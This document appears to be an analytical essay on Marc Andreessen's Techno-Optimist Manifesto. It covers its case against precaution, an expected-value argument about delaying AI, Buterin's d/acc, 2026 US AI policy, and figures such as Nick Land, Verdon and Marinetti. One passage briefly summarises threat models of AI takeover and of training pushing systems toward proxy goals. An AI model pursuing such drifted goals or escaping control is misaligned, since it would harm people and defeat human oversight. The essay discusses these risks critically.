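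The evidence better supports Andreessen's claim that precaution has caused harm. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its reactors and partly replaced them with coal. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Japan also shut down reactors, and Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that higher electricity prices there led people to heat their homes less, which caused more deaths in cold weather than the accident itself did.

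Medicine is perhaps the strongest case. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm. He thinks the US drug regulator is far too slow, because people treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a late treatment as a statistic. One of his examples is the first malaria vaccine. European regulators gave it a favourable opinion in 2015, but the World Health Organization wanted pilot schemes to check some safety signals first and didn't recommend general use until 2021. Malaria was killing roughly 600,000 people a year at the time, most of them small children.

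The same caution has also saved lives, and a reviewer can't know in advance whether delaying a drug will prevent harm or cause it. In 1960 and 1961 an American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence, and the United States largely escaped a drug that harmed about 10,000 babies elsewhere.

Andreessen's objection to the precautionary principle succeeds against the strict version but mostly doesn't apply to the one that governments signed. The strict version forbids anything that its makers can't prove safe. It would have stopped fire, as Andreessen says, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it defeats itself, because refusing to act carries risks too. It would forbid both a nuclear reactor and the coal plant that replaces it. The version governments signed, in the UN's Rio Declaration of 1992, only rules out using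 scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

### "A form of murder"

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing. His examples of what AI could fix include car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

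The claim that slowing AI would cause deaths depends on several assumptions, the first being that the AI people want to slow is the same AI that would save lives. Fortune asked whether anyone wants to slow AI in science and medicine, and Buterin raises the possibility of a ban on extremely advanced AI that would exempt biomedical uses. This only partly answers Andreessen, because the same general models now do scientific research, and slowing them would probably delay some cures.

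Andreessen's argument also requires that preventing a rescue amount to murder. The best version of it is that a regulator who blocks a working treatment does something worse than a bystander who fails to help. That may be true, but murder ordinarily requires an intention to kill, and people who want to slow AI mostly do so because they expect it to kill people. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* points out that he doesn't say the same of deaths from too little oversight. It is hard to see why a death from excessive delay would be murder if a death from excessive haste is not. The accusation of murder is also hard to reconcile with his assurance that his enemies are ideas and not bad people, because only people can commit murder.

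Finally, faster AI must not carry a comparable chance of killing people, which was Meyer's objection and is the most important condition. Suppose AI would save *L* lives a year, a delay lasts *T* years, *N* people are alive, and the delay lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by *d*. Then the delay saves lives on balance whenever

*d* × *N* > *L* × *T*.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. On the assumption most generous to Andreessen, AI would immediately prevent all of these deaths. A one-year delay would then mean 60 million deaths, but it would still be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a reduction of about 0.07 points would be enough. Counting people not yet born would lower the threshold further.

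Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10% on average. At 5%, the year's delay would have to remove about a seventh of the danger under the generous assumption, and about a seventieth under the other. Those averages are guesses. Andreessen can still argue that the risk is close to zero, or that a delay would not reduce it because rivals would carry on and nobody would learn anything useful in the meantime. Both arguments are serious and could be correct. But a person has to settle them before deciding which side's policy would lead to deaths, and calling one side's policy murder assumes they are already settled.

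Some of the people who built the technology think the risk is far from negligible. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover. In "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), he argued that training pushes AI systems towards easily measured goals, which may drift away from what people want. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has said since 2023 that AI could overtake human intelligence sooner than he once expected, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Two experts' judgements don't establish a probability, and a takeover need not kill everyone. But anyone who gives their view even modest weight will find it hard to keep *d* × *N* small, unless they think delay is useless.

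An AI that always obeys could still be dangerous. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that what matters most is how much power a system gives to itself or its user. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, for example with an engineered virus. No such recipe is known today. If some exist, faster science will find them sooner, along with the cures. Nielsen also plausibly suggests that clever people disagree so sharply about this risk because physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much may still be undiscovered in the material world, while economists are trained to think about scarcity and markets.

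### Buterin's alternative: d/acc

Buterin shares much of Andreessen's optimism but thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that don't require a powerful authority to run them. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade, which helped it survive with a weak central government.

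He applies this to four fields:

- **Physical defence** is mainly infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war.
- **Biological defence** includes clean indoor air, cheap tests and early detection of outbreaks. Buterin wants people everywhere to have a vaccine or similar protection within a month of a pandemic's start, so that governments don't need to impose mandates.
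- **Cyber defence** covers attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is. Cryptography can help here: a "zero-knowledge proof" lets you show that you are a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen.
- **Information defence** covers disputes where people don't agree on who the attacker is. Buterin likes Community Notes, the system on X that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

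The last of these gives d/acc a way to deal with falsehoods online without putting a company's moderators in charge, which the manifesto lacks. Buterin also disputes Andreessen's idea of a techno-capital machine. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate brought in engineers and public money. On this view, some progress came partly from people who sounded like its enemies.

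Still, d/acc has a gap where AI is concerned. Smog and the ozone hole developed slowly, so people had decades to fix them after the damage began. With a superintelligent AI, people might not get a second attempt. Such an AI may also favour attackers, because it is easy to measure whether a message persuaded someone and much harder to measure whether they were right to be persuaded.

Buterin admits that defensive technology doesn't settle what to do about superintelligence. He distrusts the idea of a single global project, and in all nine of his small online polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to letting any one group have a monopoly. He also doubts that many competing AIs would stay in balance. He tentatively favours a bold alternative, which is to join human brains more closely to computers.

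Buterin later became more specific in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Coinlive's summary, he made two proposals for AI safety. The first would make users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. The second, which he would turn to if liability proved too weak, is a "soft pause" built into hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Although Buterin describes d/acc as a subspecies of e/acc, he wants the means to carry out a deceleration that Andreessen would call murder. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive technology after Buterin's essay.

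### From the list to Washington

Andreessen already had political access when he published the manifesto. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, listened to him, and that he was due at Schumer's AI forum the following week. He campaigned openly later. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to start-ups and promised to support or oppose politicians of either party on that issue alone.

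The new agenda carried over one of the manifesto's enemies almost word for word, giving monopolies and cartels the same motto, "We don't care, because we don't have to." The manifesto denounces a whole way of thinking, but the agenda makes the much narrower complaint that large companies use regulation to keep small ones out. It also credits government laboratories and public research money with contributing to America's success. The agenda's argument is better because it is narrower, although Andreessen's seat on Meta's board made him an awkward spokesman for it.

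Later that month the two men endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes them describing a three-hour dinner with Trump and reading aloud his platform's promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Horowitz compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour. "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them", he said. This is a milder form of the manifesto's case against precaution, since it allows for regulation once a problem has appeared.

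Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt piece, thinks their real motive was access, citing how long they spent complaining that Biden would not meet them. They plainly resented this, but they also had policy grievances over cryptocurrency and antitrust as well as AI, and the quotations don't show which mattered more. Masnick also says that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but in the passage Masnick quotes, Andreessen claims only to have discussed the policy and "confirmed" it.

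Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By then Andreessen had told the journalist Bari Weiss that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Trump had also named Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, an adviser on AI. In August 2025 a16z was among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation of AI. These events are good evidence that Andreessen and his firm had influence, but not that the manifesto did. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they can't tell how such ideas reach policymakers.

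Andreessen's side got what it wanted only briefly. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would deal with the government before releasing their most advanced models (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). According to Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, companies would give the government 30 days to review a model. Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Even so, Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* judged the final order broader in reach than Biden's,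 which had compelled some developers to share safety tests.

Ten days later the government went further and imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the company had given officials a preview and worked with them to reduce the risks. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Earlier controls had mostly covered chips and computing hardware.

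a16z's own material from that year shows no change of mind about the manifesto. The notes to the episode that Andreessen and Horowitz reissued in January praise the essay for challenging a "prevailing pessimistic narrative around technology" and leave out the enemies.

Others in the industry did change their minds, at least about regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relays a Politico report that executives at frontier AI companies considered Trump's improvised controls more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The industry had donated heavily to elect him on the promise that he would leave AI alone, and it was now asking for formal rules. A company can plan around a published procedure, but a sudden export control can close its foreign markets overnight. Andreessen lists bureaucracy among his enemies, but the fixed procedures these executives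 wanted are much of what a bureaucracy provides.

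## The patron saints: who is listed and what they believed

The 56 names at the end of the manifesto stand in for its references, a job they do badly. A reader who doubts the 2% estimate can at least find Nordhaus among them, but a reader who doubts that Nixon wanted 1,000 nuclear plants has nowhere to look. The names sort roughly like this:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Free-market economists and libertarian writers | 13 | Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises, Milton Friedman |
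| Economists and historians of growth and innovation | 11 | Joel Mokyr, Paul Romer, Deirdre McCloskey |
| Scientists, mathematicians and inventors | 8 | Ada Lovelace, John von Neumann, Doug Engelbart |
| Writers on technology and progress | 10 | Julian Simon, Matt Ridley, Virginia Postrel |
| Philosophers, artists and other historians | 10 | Friedrich Nietzsche, Bertrand Russell, Andy Warhol |
| X accounts | 3 | @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @PessimistsArc |
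| Fictional characters | 1 | John Galt |

The groups overlap (Simon, for one, was an economist). The X accounts come first only because Andreessen sorted the list by first name and "@" comes before "A".

Seven of the saints have won Nobel prizes. Mokyr shared the economics prize in 2025, two years after the manifesto, for work on how technological progress became self-sustaining. He argues that growth took off in Europe when scientists and craftsmen began to exchange what they knew, in societies that tolerated new ideas. His work is probably the best scholarly support on the list for Andreessen's belief that bad ideas can hold technology back.

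John Galt is the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957). He invents a motor that would supply almost free power, then abandons it and persuades other inventors to withdraw their work because he objects to how society treats them. Withholding the motor makes him a strange choice of patron saint for Andreessen, who calls delaying life-saving AI a form of murder.

### Saints who disagree

Andreessen promises that reading these people will make anyone a techno-optimist, but Bertrand Russell is more likely to have the opposite effect. Russell was a socialist who feared, in *Icarus* (1924), that science would serve the power of ruling groups more than human happiness. In 1955 he and Albert Einstein warned that nuclear weapons might end the human race, the kind of warning Andreessen calls demoralising. Russell also wanted a four-hour working day, whereas Andreessen writes that man "was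 meant to be useful, to be productive, to be proud".

The economists on the list conflict with the manifesto on points closer to its central argument. Andreessen rejects a basic income, but in 1962 Milton Friedman proposed something similar, a negative income tax, which pays people a fraction of the amount by which their earnings fall below a threshold. With a threshold of $30,000 and a rate of 50%, someone who earns nothing receives $15,000, and someone who earns $10,000 receives $10,000. Unlike a basic income, the payment shrinks as earnings rise, but both policies guarantee everyone a minimum income.

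Romer, like Nordhaus, is a patron saint who wants a new tax. In 2019 he proposed one on targeted advertising, to push companies like Meta, where Andreessen was a director, into a different business.

Andreessen also borrows the phrase "slouching toward Utopia" from the economist Brad DeLong, and takes it to mean making things better as we go. DeLong's 2022 book, *Slouching Towards Utopia*, is gloomier. He argues that technology and markets made humanity enormously richer after 1870 but brought it nowhere near utopia. This was partly because markets respond only to people who own something, while people believe they have rights beyond property rights.

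Some of the saints could not stand each other. The historian Paul Johnson gave Russell a hostile chapter of his own in *Intellectuals* (1988).

The list is better for including Russell, because any good reading list contains disagreements. A reader who works through this one will find strong arguments against several of Andreessen's claims.

### Nick Land's technocapital

Nick Land matters more to the manifesto than most of the other patron saints because Andreessen credits him with the idea of the techno-capital machine. Andreessen has also called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to a New Yorker article reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

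Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and gave his best-known talk, *Meltdown*, there in 1994. In it, he imagines a "technocapital singularity" capturing the Earth. Trade and technology speed each other up until the social order crumbles and markets "learn to manufacture intelligence". People mostly get in the way of this process. Land calls man "a problem, drag" for capital and predicts that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

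The exact phrase "techno-capital machine" seems to be Andreessen's own. Observational Epidemiology (2023) quotes a critic who insists that Land's term is simply "techno-capital" and wonders whether Andreessen has read him. Andreessen's slip is small, since Land writes about machines constantly. The critic makes a small slip too, saying that Land moved to Singapore when he moved to Shanghai. The critic's other complaint, that the manifesto gets Land "exactly backwards", is much more serious.

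Land's 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* sets out the idea in plainer language. A thermostat uses negative feedback. It turns the heating off when a room gets too warm, so the temperature stays near the level someone chose. Capitalism, in Land's account, uses positive feedback, because commerce pays for machines, the machines expand commerce, and the larger profits pay for more machines. Nobody has set a target, so Land concludes that the process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master".

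Andreessen describes the same loop but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes "It serves us" and "All the machines work for us", but doesn't explain why they would continue to. He calls the common complaint that machines take choices away from people "undoubtedly true", and answers only that abundance more than makes up for it.

Land's version has more of an argument behind it. Competition rewards firms that grow, and a firm that keeps people on when machines would be cheaper will tend to lose. But the loop depends on property and law, which governments can change, and Land more or less admits this. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, he told the philosopher Vincent Lê that the Chinese were "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening", and he worries that China's government could contain it again. If a state can do that, people have more control over capitalism than a host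 usually has over its parasite.

Land is less of an outsider on the list than he first appears. He told Lê that Hayek is the economist whose instincts he shares, because both see order emerging from below without a planner. For Hayek, though, prices help people pursue their own purposes. Mises is even further from Land. As Lê pointed out, Mises rejected the idea that the market is an autonomous machine and traced everything in it back to individuals' decisions, a view that rules out the techno-capital machine both Land and Andreessen describe.

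Like the people Andreessen accuses of demoralising society, Land expects superintelligent AI to displace humanity, but he doesn't want to prevent it. On the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast in 2026, Matt Southey, who wrote his doctorate on Land, attributed this to Land's rejection of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal, even turning everything into paperclips. Land thinks all goals are really means, so a powerful mind has no final goal to get wrong. He also thinks greater intelligence brings higher values.

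Southey rightly called this position extremely contentious. Almost any goal requires resources, but that doesn't mean gathering resources is the only goal anyone has. Southey also named the main difference between Land and e/acc, whose supporters want acceleration "for the benefit of humans".

### Land's politics

Land left academia after a breakdown in the late 1990s and later settled in Shanghai. In 2012 he published "The Dark Enlightenment", a long essay that gave a philosophy to neoreaction, an online movement against democracy. He argues that democracies keep moving wealth from productive people to unproductive ones until they ruin themselves. He admires the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants to run states as companies.

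Third Bit (2026) attacks the manifesto for honouring Nick Land, whose followers consider equality and human rights mistakes. A speaker on Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* took the citation as evidence that these ideas had infiltrated Silicon Valley, and said Andreessen cites Land "and others in his sphere". Yarvin, the obvious candidate, isn't on the list. The manifesto praises liberal democracies, names authoritarianism as an enemy and calls technology "the ultimate open society". Andreessen inverted Land's economics and left his politics out of the text. He almost certainly knew about the politics, and his firm, a16z, certainly did by October 2025, when it advertised a podcast episode, *Who Is Nick Land?* (2025), by Dell, Boyle and colleagues, as partly about "Silicon Valley’s favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher".

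Writers who know accelerationism well tend to make the opposite complaint, that the manifesto contains too little of Land's thought. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses e/acc as old-fashioned market optimism under a new name. This seems closer to the truth about Andreessen, whose loop of falling prices and new demand would make sense to an economist who had never heard of Land.

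In Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, Land said he had "no idea" how far his influence in the industry reached. He doesn't share the manifesto's cheerfulness. *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* quotes him telling Sobchak that "the acceleration isn't progress" and describing optimism and pessimism as emotional categories that don't apply.

Land would probably still count e/acc as an ally. When the conversation with Lê turned to communists who want to speed capitalism up so that it abolishes work, he said "I'm your brother", though he expects a different outcome. Early in 2026 he visited San Francisco, met people in the industry and was delighted by what they were building.

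### Beff Jezos and the physics of growth

When the manifesto appeared, hardly anyone knew who @BasedBeffJezos was. That December, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, as Lonsdale describes in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. Verdon founded e/acc with @bayeslord and others, and used thermodynamics to justify it.

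The argument starts with research by the physicist Jeremy England on how matter behaves when an outside source, such as sunlight, keeps feeding it energy. Take a microscopic change that releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*. The chance of the change, compared with the chance of its exact reverse, is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the forward change is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore very hard to undo. England suggested that matter may, over time, collect in arrangements that are good at absorbing and releasing energy, and that this may help to explain life.

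Verdon extends the idea from cells to civilisations. Intelligence and capitalism are very good at finding and using energy, so he thinks the universe favours their growth and people should encourage it.

The physics doesn't support his conclusion. England's ratio compares how likely a change is with how likely its reverse is, so it can't predict which of two different changes will happen. A forest fire releases energy much faster than a living forest, but that doesn't show that the universe favours fires. The step from "favours" to "should" is even weaker. If physics made growth inevitable, growth would not need our help, and if physics only made it likely, we would still have to ask whether it was good, since harmful things such as disease also spread readily.

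The argument also gives no reason why people should be part of the future. An AI that replaced humanity and covered the planet in power stations would use plenty of energy, so Verdon's premise leads back to Land's position. A defender of Verdon in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* replies that Verdon doesn't expect this outcome, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. That is a decent moral view, but it depends on the value of consciousness rather than on thermodynamics. The defender thinks the real disagreement is about whether markets alone keep AI aligned with human interests, which is a question for economics and computer science.

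Both founders are less reckless than the movement's slogans suggest. In *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account of the movement in The New Atlantis, both say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord calls "reliability engineering".

Verdon's company, Extropic, is trying to put thermodynamics to more practical use in computer chips. Ordinary chips suppress random electrical noise in their circuits, whereas Extropic's use it to generate the random samples that some AI models need. In October 2025 the company unveiled its first test hardware and published simulations in which its design matched a graphics chip on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. It planned a much larger chip for 2026. Engineers can test this energy claim, unlike the claim about the will of the universe, but the image task is far simpler than running a leading language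 model.

The third account, @PessimistsArc, belongs to Pessimists Archive, which collects old newspaper scares about things such as bicycles, novels and radio. The clippings show that people often panic about harmless inventions, but they can't show what share of alarms are false, because the archive leaves out the true ones. Public health experts warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would poison people. They were right, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

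### A line from Marinetti

In a passage on courage and adventure, Andreessen says he is paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place", which he doesn't name. It is the *Manifesto of Futurism*, published in 1909 by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, whom Andreessen lists as a patron saint. Marinetti wrote that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces, to make them bow before man. Andreessen replaces poetry with technology and keeps nearly everything else: "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown".

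Two points later in his own manifesto, Marinetti glorifies war, which he calls the world's only hygiene, and contempt for women. In 1919 he co-wrote the *Fascist Manifesto*, the first platform of Mussolini's movement. He quarrelled with the party the next year but later supported the regime again.

The 1919 Fascist Manifesto, which Marinetti co-wrote, called for a minimum wage, an eight-hour day, votes for women and a heavy tax on capital. Critics who cite it rarely mention these demands. Andreessen would oppose many of them, so his link to the document through Marinetti tells us little about his politics.

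Andreessen could have quoted many sentences in praise of invention, but he picked Marinetti's 1909 line about violence and domination and followed it with "We are not victims, we are conquerors." In his version the target of the violence is ignorance, which is an important change because nobody gets hurt. But the choice still shows that he admires aggression as a virtue in itself, and he lists it among his values a few paragraphs later. Leaving out Marinetti's name also kept most readers from asking what came next in the original.

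### Creed, reaction or reading list?

Ezra Klein, writing in the New York Times in October 2023, called the outlook "reactionary futurism". Reactionaries usually tell a story of a strong past and a soft present. Klein thought Andreessen's circle had added technology to that story by claiming that people once had the appetite for risk and dominance that drives invention, and have lost it. The manifesto supports his reading, since Andreessen says people "properly glorified" technology for centuries "until recently", and Nietzsche's Last Man fits the same story. The label suits Andreessen's economics less well, because Hayek and Romer don't long for a lost age.

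Elizabeth Spiers, also in the Times, called the manifesto "rambling and often contradictory" and thought the Unabomber's was more coherent. The insult is unfair because the economic argument is fairly easy to follow, but she is right about the contradictions.

Henry Farrell and other critics read the manifesto as a statement of faith. The historian Adam Tooze saw in it a "faith-based view of history", and Nathan Robinson made a similar complaint in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs. Andreessen invites the comparison by naming patron saints and announcing that he has come "to bring the good news". Max Olson, who shared the manifesto from Andreessen's Substack and said it closely matched his own beliefs, also asked whether the ideology was "slowly moving toward religion status".

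Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, defended the manifesto in City Journal. The best general defence of the list is that recommending an author doesn't mean agreeing with everything the author wrote. Nobody could agree with both Russell and Mises, and nobody accuses Andreessen of wanting nuclear disarmament because he listed Russell. Listing Land and Marinetti likewise doesn't show that he shares Land's contempt for democracy or Marinetti's love of war. The defence works less well for the idea he took from Land and the sentence he took from Marinetti, because he used both in his own argument and readers can fairly hold him to them.
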